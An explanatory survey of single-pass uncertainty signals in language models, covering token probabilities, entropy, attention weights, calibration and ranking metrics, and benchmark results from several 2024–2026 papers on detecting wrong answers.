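# Single-pass uncertainty signals in language models: token probabilities, attention and their limits

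## How a language model's probabilities and attention can be read as uncertainty

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer one small piece at a time, and the answer is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. Research on uncertainty quantification tries to give each answer a number that a reader or another program can use to decide how far to trust it. A low number can be a reason to withhold the answer, look for a source, ask the user what they meant, or spend more computation on the problem. Some methods get this number with little extra computation from quantities the model already produces as it writes, namely the probabilities it gives to words and the attention weights and internal vectors used to compute those probabilities. Researchers call these scores single-pass uncertainty signals.

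The matter is a live one because leading models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not fully correct (wrong, partial or declined). In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put that rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and at 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra; in November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. (A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the answers are wrong. It means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining.)

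### How a model writes an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

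Greedy decoding then picks the most probable token every time, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. In the example, the leading token's probability is 0.84 at a temperature of 1, rises to 0.98 at 0.5 and falls to 0.63 at 2. The order of the tokens stays the same, so greedy decoding would pick the same token at all three temperatures. The first reason to treat these probabilities with care is that the same model, prompt and answer can yield 98% or 63% depending on a setting that has nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

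Once the model has picked a token, it appends the token to the text and runs again to get the next distribution. The token probability is the probability the model gave to a token it wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the sequence probability of the whole answer, by the chain rule of probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

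where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer of $n$ tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have a sequence probability of 0.68.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but this does not always produce the model's most probable answer, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the answer can open with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4), and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and reaches a probability of 0.30, while starting with B would have reached 0.36.

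### Attention and hidden states

A language model turns a prompt into logits by passing it through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical large model. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds an update to it. The running total at a given layer is the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model rescales the newest token's hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to produce the logits for the next token, so that hidden state holds all the information the model uses to choose the next token.

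Most of the processing inside a layer treats each position in the text separately. Attention is the exception. After "The capital of Australia is", the vector for "is" starts out with nothing about Australia in it, and attention is the mechanism that can bring the country in from the token before. Each layer contains a number of attention heads. For the current position a head computes a query vector $q$, and for that position and every earlier one it computes a key vector $k_j$. It compares the query with each key and puts the results through a softmax:

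$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $t$ is the current position and $d$ the length of the vectors. The results $a_j$ are the attention weights. They sum to one at each position, so each weight is the share of the head's reading that goes to one token. The head then takes a third vector from each position, the value vector, averages these vectors using the weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the hidden state.

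An attention weight measures how much a head draws on a token's position, but not what information the head passes on from it, which depends on the value vector. A token with a large weight can therefore contribute little to the result.

There are also far more attention weights than token probabilities. For a 300-token text whose last 200 tokens are the answer, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each produces about 46 million attention weights, compared with 200 token probabilities for the answer. Anyone using the weights must first choose which heads and positions to read.

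*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges these quantities in the order in which the model computes them. Attention weights help determine the updates that attention heads add to the hidden state, and the hidden state determines the token probabilities. Grouping whole answers by meaning and adding up their probabilities then gives a distribution over meanings. Each step loses information. For example, summing the updates loses which head contributed what, and grouping by meaning loses the wording. In principle, the hidden state therefore contains all the information in the next-token distribution it produces. It isn't necessarily a better place to look for uncertainty, though, because it consists of thousands of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have to find which combination of them goes with wrong answers, usually by training a small classifier (a probe)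 on examples. Much of the disagreement in this area is about whether the extra information justifies that work.

### What "single-pass" means

The name "single-pass" is slightly misleading, because an answer of $n$ tokens takes $n$ forward passes, each a run of the network from bottom to top. The pass over the prompt yields the first token, and each later token needs another. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to methods that can produce a score from a single generation, as opposed to methods that compare several generated answers. These methods may still require training in advance, so a probe fitted on thousands of labelled answers counts if it needs only one answer when it is used.

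The best-known alternative is semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Suppose that, of ten sampled answers to the question about Australia's capital, eight mean "Canberra" and two mean "Sydney". Counting each sample equally, the entropy is $-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.50. Ten answers with one meaning would score 0, and an even split between the two cities would score 0.69. This method requires ten answers instead of one, plus a second model or some other procedure to judge which answers match in meaning. Single-pass signals are attractive mainly because they need so little computation, but the extra computation can be worthwhile. When Ou and colleagues ran 21 methods on five models, across trivia, school mathematics and programming, the two best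 methods overall measured agreement among several answers.

An alternative that needs less computation is to ask the model how sure it is. It can state a percentage, or it can judge its own answer true or false, in which case the probability of the token "True" is the score. Ou and colleagues class both methods as single-pass because neither needs a second answer. There is a good case for using the term more narrowly, because a stated confidence is more generated text, open to the same errors as the answer, whereas token probabilities, attention weights and hidden states are by-products of generating the answer. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly answered a question about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica while stating that it was "100% confident". In the narrower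 sense, a single-pass signal is a score computed from one generated answer and its by-products, and self-assessment is a separate subject.

### Probability, uncertainty and correctness

The probability of a text, the model's uncertainty and the chance that the answer is correct are easy to confuse, partly because papers use the terms differently. Shorinwa and colleagues treat uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as how spread out the model's predictions are, while confidence concerns whether a particular answer is correct, so only confidence can be checked against a right answer.

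Uncertainty is a property of the model's whole distribution over possible texts, and the probability of a text describes only one string of tokens from that distribution. Suppose the model writes a token with probability 0.5. The remaining 0.5 might all be on one other token, or it might be spread over fifty tokens with probability 0.01 each. The token probability is the same in both cases, but the token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, is 0.69 in the first and 2.65 in the second.

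Neither quantity measures the chance that an answer is correct. The simplest reason is that sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give a sequence probability of 0.36, but that doesn't mean the answer is probably false. Probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". A model could therefore put 0.9 on the right meaning and still give no single phrasing more than 0.3. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with an opinion question on which a small model's token probabilities are spread over many phrasings of the same view.

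Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. If a model has begun to write "Sydney" and the vocabulary splits the name in two, the second half will be close to certain because it finishes the spelling. An answer can therefore go wrong at one token and then have high probabilities for the tokens that complete the mistake.

Even after correcting for all of these, a high probability does not guarantee a correct answer. A model first learns by predicting the next token of existing text, which teaches it which words tend to follow which. If many people have written the same false claim, that claim is a good prediction. Gaps in the training text can also lead to errors. Shorinwa and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini, asked for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, answered 6 (the digit is 5). With such a short answer, length does not shrink the product of token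 probabilities, and there is hardly any choice of wording. Sampled answers can also agree with one another and be wrong, as Liang and colleagues show with a mathematics question. Another problem is telling whether a wide spread comes from ignorance or from an ambiguous question.

A chance of being correct makes sense only over a collection of answers, as when four in five of the answers that scored about 0.8 were right. A single answer is either right or wrong. The seventh digit is 5, so the answer 6 is wrong whatever probability the model gives it. Every test of an uncertainty score therefore needs a set of questions with known answers.

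### Two ways for a score to be good

A score can do well on such a set in two different ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. Here are six answers to six questions, three right and three wrong, with the confidence that each of three imaginary scores gives them.

| Answer | Correct? | Inflated score | Middling score | Constant score |
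|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | yes | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | no | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | no | 0.93 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | no | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| **ECE** (two bins) | | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| **PRR** | | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Three correct and three incorrect answers make nine pairs. The inflated score ranks the correct answer higher in all nine, so its AUROC is 1. The middling score does so in eight but gives answer 3 (correct) 0.4 and answer 4 (incorrect) 0.6, so its AUROC is 8/9. The constant score ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

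ECE, the expected calibration error, measures calibration. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \right|.$$

With two bins divided at 0.5, all six of the inflated score's values fall in the upper bin. Their average confidence is 0.95 and half of the answers are correct, so the ECE is 0.45. A score can therefore rank answers perfectly and still be very badly calibrated. The constant score has an ECE of zero but is useless for telling one answer from another. Liang and colleagues point out that this is true of any score that always equals the overall accuracy.

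The middling score has three answers in each bin. In the upper bin, the average confidence is 0.73 and two of three answers are correct. In the lower bin, the average is 0.27 and one of three is correct. Both gaps are 0.07, so the ECE is 0.07. With ten bins of width 0.1, another common choice, each answer is alone in its bin and the ECE rises to 0.33, even though the score and the answers haven't changed. Six answers are far too few for a serious estimate, but the choice of bins still has some effect in larger sets.

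The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures discrimination by how much the remaining answers improve as the evaluator rejects the least confident ones, one at a time. It is the total improvement over random rejection, divided by the same total for an ideal ordering that rejects the worst answers first. For the middling score, the share of remaining answers that are correct is 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 after zero to five rejections. The ideal ordering gives 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and random rejection stays at 0.50 on average. The gains over random add up to 1.52 for the middling score and 1.85 for the ideal ordering, so the PRR is 0.82. A score that does worse than random has a negative PRR. Unlike AUROC, the PRR also works when answers are graded on a scale instead of marked right or wrong, as translations and summaries often are.

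Which property matters depends on the use. A team with time to check only the least trustworthy tenth of a model's answers needs only good ranking. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct exceeds 90%. A system that applied this rule to the inflated score would release all six answers, and half would be wrong. A cut-off of 0.95 would have separated the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, but finding that cut-off requires labelled answers.

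Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Someone with enough labelled answers can learn a conversion from raw score to observed accuracy, although it may not carry over to a different kind of question. If the conversion preserves the order of the scores, the AUROC stays the same, so it can't create a ranking that the score lacks. Many single-pass signals need converting anyway, because a value such as an entropy of 2.65 is not a percentage and can't be compared with a share of correct answers. Most of the methods that Liang and colleagues survey are evaluated with ranking metrics, and they note that some papers present a ranking result as if it were calibration. A high AUROC is evidence that the order of a signal's scores carries information about errors, but it doesn't justify reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the answer is correct.

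## The case that output token probabilities are enough

Repeated sampling estimates a distribution by drawing from it. For many short factual answers this is roundabout, because the model explicitly computes the distribution over its next token, and that token more or less settles the answer. Suppose a model that is about to name the capital of Australia puts 0.8 on the token that opens "Canberra" and 0.2 on the one that opens "Sydney". Reading the token probabilities gives this split exactly. Sampling ten answers gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.13, and about one time in nine all ten samples are "Canberra", which makes the model look completely certain. On this view, sampling uses extra compute to get a noisy estimate of probabilities the model has already computed.

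The argument is strongest for answers of a few words that the model gives from memory. *IUQ* (2026), a method for long texts, notes that scores based on token probabilities become less effective as the text gets longer, so it scores short answers to questions about each claim. But even a short answer usually has several tokens, so someone has to choose how to combine their probabilities into one number.

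### From many probabilities to one score

Let $p_t$ be the token probability at position $t$ of an answer with $n$ tokens. The sequence probability is the product of these numbers, and three other simple scores use nothing else:

$$\text{length-normalised probability} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Big)^{1/n},$$

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t, \qquad \text{minimum token probability} = \min_t \, p_t.$$

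The length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and its reciprocal is the perplexity. Papers often report the negative logarithm of a product rather than the product itself, because multiplying hundreds of probabilities produces numbers too small for a computer to represent accurately.

Other scores also use the tokens that the model did not write. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, the token entropy is

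$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v),$$

and the score for the whole answer is either the mean or the maximum of $H_t$ over all positions. The margin is the gap between the two most probable tokens, $m_t = p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$, usually averaged over the answer.

A model might give a four-token answer with token probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.99, then add a harmless closing phrase of six tokens at 0.98 each.

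| Score | Four tokens | Ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Sequence probability | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The doubtful token is the same in both columns, but the longer answer is less trustworthy by one score and much more trustworthy by two others.

The minimum detects a single low-probability token anywhere in the answer, even among many confident ones. But it misses moderate doubt spread over many tokens. Twenty tokens at 0.70 each have a minimum of 0.70, which is higher than in the example above, though their product is only 0.0008. A low minimum can come from an unusual adjective as easily as from a wrong name, and longer answers have more chances to include a low-probability token.

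The sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so it can reveal an answer that is slightly uncertain throughout. However, every extra token lowers it, even a harmless one. The arithmetic and geometric means remove most of this length penalty, but each high-probability token reduces the effect of a low-probability one. This problem is worse for the arithmetic mean. With nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.89 and the geometric mean is 0.63.

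Dilution happens in practice because the first words of a wrong name make the rest easy to predict. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for an explanation about Obama and the model answers "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The model's confidence is near zero up to "Harry Potter" and near its maximum from "Philosopher" onwards, so the average rises with the length of the name.

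Entropy and margin can disagree at a single position. Suppose the top token has probability 0.45. In one case, a second token has 0.40 and fifteen others have 0.01 each. In another, 55 tokens have 0.01 each. The margin is 0.05 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so the first is more uncertain by margin. The entropies are 1.42 and 2.89 nats, so the second is more uncertain by entropy. A near-tie would be likely when a model has two candidate names, and a long tail when it has no information about the answer or when there are many ways to begin a sentence.

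These formulas are older than chatbots. Blatz and colleagues used sequence probabilities as early as 2004 for quality estimation, the task of judging a translation without a human reference to compare it with. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared the length-normalised log-probability and the mean token entropy from neural systems with human ratings in six language pairs. They also tried the standard deviation of the log-probabilities, because word probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5. Researchers still cite their work for the averages. For example, *LProp* (November 2026), a paper on AI agents, credits both mean token entropy and the mean negative log-probability to it.

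The same scores were applied to large language models mostly as baselines. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used two unfinished sentences to explain why the scores might work. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has seen plenty of text about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the distribution is flat, and whatever the model picks is likely to be wrong. The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages and labelled all 1,908 sentences, of which 73% contained something false. GPT-3's token probabilities reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.83, while a random score would get 0.73, the share of false sentences. Checking each sentence against 20 sampled passages did considerably better, so the paper is mostly known as an argument for sampling. However, its passages averaged 185 tokens, and token probabilities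 shouldn't be expected to do best on text that long.

### Why one likely answer might suffice

For several years, researchers used the sequence probability of a single answer as a baseline with no particular justification. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) supplied a justification that starts from scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a probabilistic forecast against the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected grade by stating the true distribution. Any proper scoring rule also provides a measure of uncertainty, which is the expected penalty for forecasting a distribution when the outcomes are drawn from that same distribution.

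Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for an outcome $y$ is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Its expected value is the entropy over all possible answers, which most sampling methods try to estimate (semantic entropy replaces the answers with their meanings). Nobody can compute this entropy exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already gives $10^{15}$ possible strings of three tokens.

Under the zero-one score, the penalty is 0 if the outcome is the most probable answer $y^*$ and 1 if it is anything else. The expected penalty is then

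$$\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - \mathbb{1}[y = y^*]\big) = 1 - p(y^* \mid x),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum over all possible answers has gone, and only the probability of one answer is left. That expression is also the chance that a fresh sample from the model would differ from its top answer. So a researcher who samples ten answers and counts how many match the top one word for word is estimating $p(y^* \mid x)$, a number that one pass over the top answer gives directly.

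Finding $y^*$ would still require a search through all the strings. Aichberger and colleagues settle for the greedy answer, and call the resulting score G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, but the loss seems small. On TriviaQA, beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable complete one, improved the ranking only slightly over greedy decoding. Scoring an answer drawn at random did clearly worse than scoring the greedy one. The decoding method therefore matters, because the theory covers the model's most likely answer, and a user who sets a high temperature may be reading a different one.

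They also proved bounds on how many samples each quantity needs. Suppose that answers with a log-probability within one unit of the best answer's hold 0.3 of the total probability. Ten samples are then enough to find one of them with 95% confidence. If log-probabilities range over 20 units, estimating the entropy to within one unit at the same confidence takes about 740 samples. These are worst-case bounds, and real distributions probably need fewer samples. The maximum was also easier to estimate in a simulation with 2,000 artificial distributions small enough to compute exactly. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates from several samples still varied a lot.

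Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their argument. The full expected penalty has two parts: the spread of the model's own distribution, and how far that distribution may lie from the one a correctly trained model would have. They drop the second part, as nearly everyone does, because it is too hard to estimate. The first part is a sound measure of how undecided the model is, but experiments are needed to show whether undecided models are wrong more often.

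Their own experiment used three sets of questions and six models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each before and after instruction tuning). G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, against 0.707 for the best of five measures that used ten samples. It scored higher in 13 of 18 settings, five of them by a statistically significant margin. It scored lower in all three settings with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, which is the closest of the six to the models people talk to. The form of the answer mattered more than the choice of method. G-NLL scored between 0.79 and 0.84 when the models answered in short phrases graded by word overlap, but between 0.56 and 0.65 when they answered in full sentences graded by another model.

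The derivation ends at $p(y^* \mid x)$ and gives no reason to normalise for length by taking the $n$-th root, which Aichberger and colleagues argue makes the score worse. Results in *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) support this. Over five open models and three sets of questions, the likelihood of the top answer averaged an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.646 for its length-normalised version. The plain likelihood was better in 12 of the 15 combinations, all except the three with Gemma-7B. It also beat semantic entropy, which averaged 0.618, in all 15. Semantic density, a stronger sampling method, came much closer, at 0.709.

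Nguyen and colleagues instead take their results to show that one answer is not enough. Their score, which combines the probabilities of the most likely answers among ten samples, averaged 0.739. This supports using output probabilities but counts against relying on a single answer. The unnormalised score's advantage may also come partly from the grading, since automatic graders that count overlapping words can favour short answers, a problem that affects many comparisons in this field.

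### First-token confidence

If the first token settles the answer, even the sequence probability uses more than it needs. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this directly. Their score looks at a single position, the first token of the greedy answer that carries content, skipping white space, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". It takes the 100 highest probabilities there, rescales them to sum to one, and converts their entropy into a confidence:

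$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} \tilde{p}_i \log \tilde{p}_i, \qquad \phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}.$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. An even split between two tokens gives 0.85, so the score is not the probability of being right.

Gabriel and Wang tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. The models answered from memory, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded the answers as correct or incorrect. For comparison, Gabriel and Wang sampled ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, grouped them by meaning with a small language-inference model, and measured semantic agreement, the share that meant the same as the greedy answer. They also asked each model to state its confidence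 from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC of each score. The last column gives the $p$-value for the first token's lead over semantic agreement, calculated by resampling the questions 1,000 times.

| Questions | Model | First token | Semantic agreement | Stated confidence | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 | 0.082 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 | <0.001 |
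| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| **Mean** | | **0.820** | **0.793** | **0.700** | |

The first-token score beats semantic agreement in all six rows, but significantly in only three, and about two fifths of the total gain comes from Mistral on PopQA. Gabriel and Wang therefore say that their score matches semantic agreement, not that it is better across the board. Even a match is striking, because their score needs one answer and semantic agreement needs eleven. A little of the lead may come from ties. Semantic agreement is a share of ten samples, so it can take only eleven values and leaves many answers tied, and the AUROC counts each tie as half. The first-token score is continuous and avoids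 these ties.

Combining the two scores gave more telling evidence that sampling reveals little that isn't already in the output distribution. The correlation between first-token confidence and semantic agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. A logistic regression on both improved the AUROC over first-token confidence alone by 0.021 on average and 0.045 at most. That is a small gain for ten extra answers, which fits the view that most of the information is in the first token. But the gain is nearly as large as first-token confidence's lead over semantic agreement, so sampling does seem to add some information that the first token lacks.

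They also checked whether the confidence score was just measuring answer length, since wrong answers tend to be longer. The score correlated only weakly with length, from −0.11 to −0.25. After they controlled for correctness, the correlation nearly vanished on PopQA but stayed at about −0.18 on TriviaQA for Llama and Mistral, so the score still depends slightly on length in those cases.

The paper lists many limits. The tests covered only short answers in English, two sets of questions and three small open models, and the judge belonged to the same family as one of the models it graded. The experiment fixed the number of tokens at 100 without trying others, and the score is not expected to catch false answers that the model gives with high confidence. The experiment also left out the obvious alternative, the sequence probability of the whole answer. It is good evidence that a score from one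 greedy answer can match a method that needs eleven answers, but it doesn't show that the first token works better than all the tokens together.

Work on individual tokens makes the choice of position plausible. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) finds that the first token of a false stretch of text is easier to detect than the tokens that follow it. Of the signals tested, entropy separated the two groups best. No signal worked reliably at every position, and entropy worked less well further into the false stretch, as one would expect if later tokens merely complete the mistake.

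### Generated code

Programs are a harder test because they are long, a single wrong token can break one, and the syntax nearly determines most of the other tokens. But a grader can often check them by running them. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tried the standard scores on 1,711 programming problems: 1,055 in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in the database language SQL. They used five closed models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, and an SQL query if its output matched that of a reference query.

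The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models. Bouchard and colleagues rescale entropy so that high values mean confidence. This doesn't change the ranking of answers, so the table uses the plain names.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Mean margin | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
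| Maximum token entropy | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Functional entropy (ten extra samples) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

As the ten-token example suggests, scores that average over the program come last, and scores based on its least certain point do better. Maximum token entropy was the best of the five token-based scores in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The averages also hide some failures. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.58 in Python and 0.53 in SQL, not far from guessing, while the maximum entropy reached 0.77 and 0.62. Bouchard and colleagues suspect that the rigid syntax of SQL produces high token probabilities whether or not the query is right.

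Sampling did better still, but only with a different way of grouping answers by meaning. The usual method relies on a language-inference model, which can't tell apart programs that behave differently. It put nearly all of the programs into one group, and semantic entropy was close to chance in all three languages, with a single exception. Functional entropy instead uses a large language model to judge whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. With this change, methods that compare samples did best in 11 of the 15 combinations, and five samples worked nearly as well as ten.

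So the strong form of the claim fails on code, because ten samples and a good judge provide a fair amount of information that one program's token probabilities don't, especially in Python and SQL. A weaker form holds. A single score from one program's token probabilities beat sampling with a poor judge, and for Java the gap between functional entropy and maximum token entropy was only 0.02. For Java with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the minimum token probability beat every other method in the study. Bouchard and colleagues recommend the maximum-entropy score, which they rescale and call minimum token negentropy, when sampling is impractical.

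### Learning how to read the distribution

The best way to summarise token probabilities depends on the task, and researchers keep proposing new ones. The baselines in *TRACE* (2026) include the entropy of the first few tokens, the entropy of the last few, and the variance and slope of entropy over the answer. Researchers can also learn a formula from labelled answers instead of picking one by hand, still using only output probabilities.

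Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, start from a score with no learning in it. Their entropy production rate is the mean token entropy over the $K$ most probable tokens at each position:

$$\text{EPR} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_t^{(k)} \log_2 p_t^{(k)},$$

where $p_t^{(k)}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most probable token. They used 15 tokens, because commercial services return at most about 20. Little gets lost that way. In 180,000 tokens written by Mistral Small, the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. Temperature turns out to be less of a nuisance than it might be, too. OpenAI's service and the popular serving program vLLM typically return probabilities from the raw logits, whatever temperature the user has chosen for sampling.

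The weighted version lets each rank count differently, and adds the worst position to the average:

$$\text{WEPR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k s_{k,t}\Big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k \max_t s_{k,t}, \qquad s_{k,t} = -p_t^{(k)}\log_2 p_t^{(k)}.$$

The first term captures uncertainty spread over the whole answer and the second captures a single spike, so there is no need to choose between the mean and the maximum. With 15 tokens there are 31 weights, which logistic regression fits using labelled answers.

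Moslonka and colleagues trained these weights on TriviaQA for each of four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. A judge model labeled the answers, and human annotators agreed with it on 95.7% of 1,333 answers. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the weighted score had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 for the unweighted score and 0.70 to 0.81 for SelfCheckGPT with ten samples. The closest method was another trained detector, from *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (2024), which uses a few probability features, including the minimum token probability. It scored 0.79 to 0.86 and was slightly better than the weighted score on one model. All the methods did worse on a second set of questions, WebQuestions. The weighted score, still using the weights trained on TriviaQA, scored 0.65 to 0.73 there.

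The same weights did much better at detecting when a model had answered without the page it needed. The researchers wrote 50 questions about an 81-page financial report and had the models answer them with and without the relevant page. The weighted score reached 0.82 to 0.94 at detecting the answers that lacked the page, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for SelfCheckGPT. The test was small and used only one report, and a missing page is easier to detect than a wrong answer. Detecting a missing page is still useful, because a program could respond by searching again. In these tests, the gain from extra log-probabilities levelled off at around eight to ten per token.

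Both versions discard the order of the tokens, which *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) preserves. *HALT* treats the top 20 log-probabilities at each position as a time series and adds five features, such as the entropy among the alternatives to the chosen token. It feeds this sequence, without the text itself, to a small recurrent network with 5 million parameters. The network processes the sequence in both directions, averages over the 15% of positions where its internal activity is strongest, and outputs a probability that the text contains a hallucination.

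HALT was trained on about 60,000 labelled responses from chat, question answering, summarisation and data-to-text tasks. It was tested on those four kinds of task and six others, including mathematics and code. The main measure was macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms for each class and then averages the two classes. HALT scored 67.0 overall, against 64.0 for Lettuce, a text classifier about 30 times its size. A text classifier trained on the same data as HALT scored 61.9, which suggests that the probabilities carry information about errors that the words alone don't. Length alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so it doesn't explain HALT's performance either.

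Shapiro and colleagues attribute most of the success to the order of the tokens. Their best detector trained on whole-answer statistics reached a macro-F1 of 43, while the sequence models they tried ranged from 55 to 67. That comparison probably overstates the advantage of the sequence models. Macro-F1 depends on a cut-off, and they used a single one for all ten tasks, with the result that several of the simple scores gave almost every response the same label. The gap is much smaller for ranking, which AUROC measures. On the benchmark RAGTruth, perplexity had a macro-F1 of 26 against HALT's 66, but an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.71. On code, the plain average of the entropy among alternatives scored 67, while HALT scored 48.

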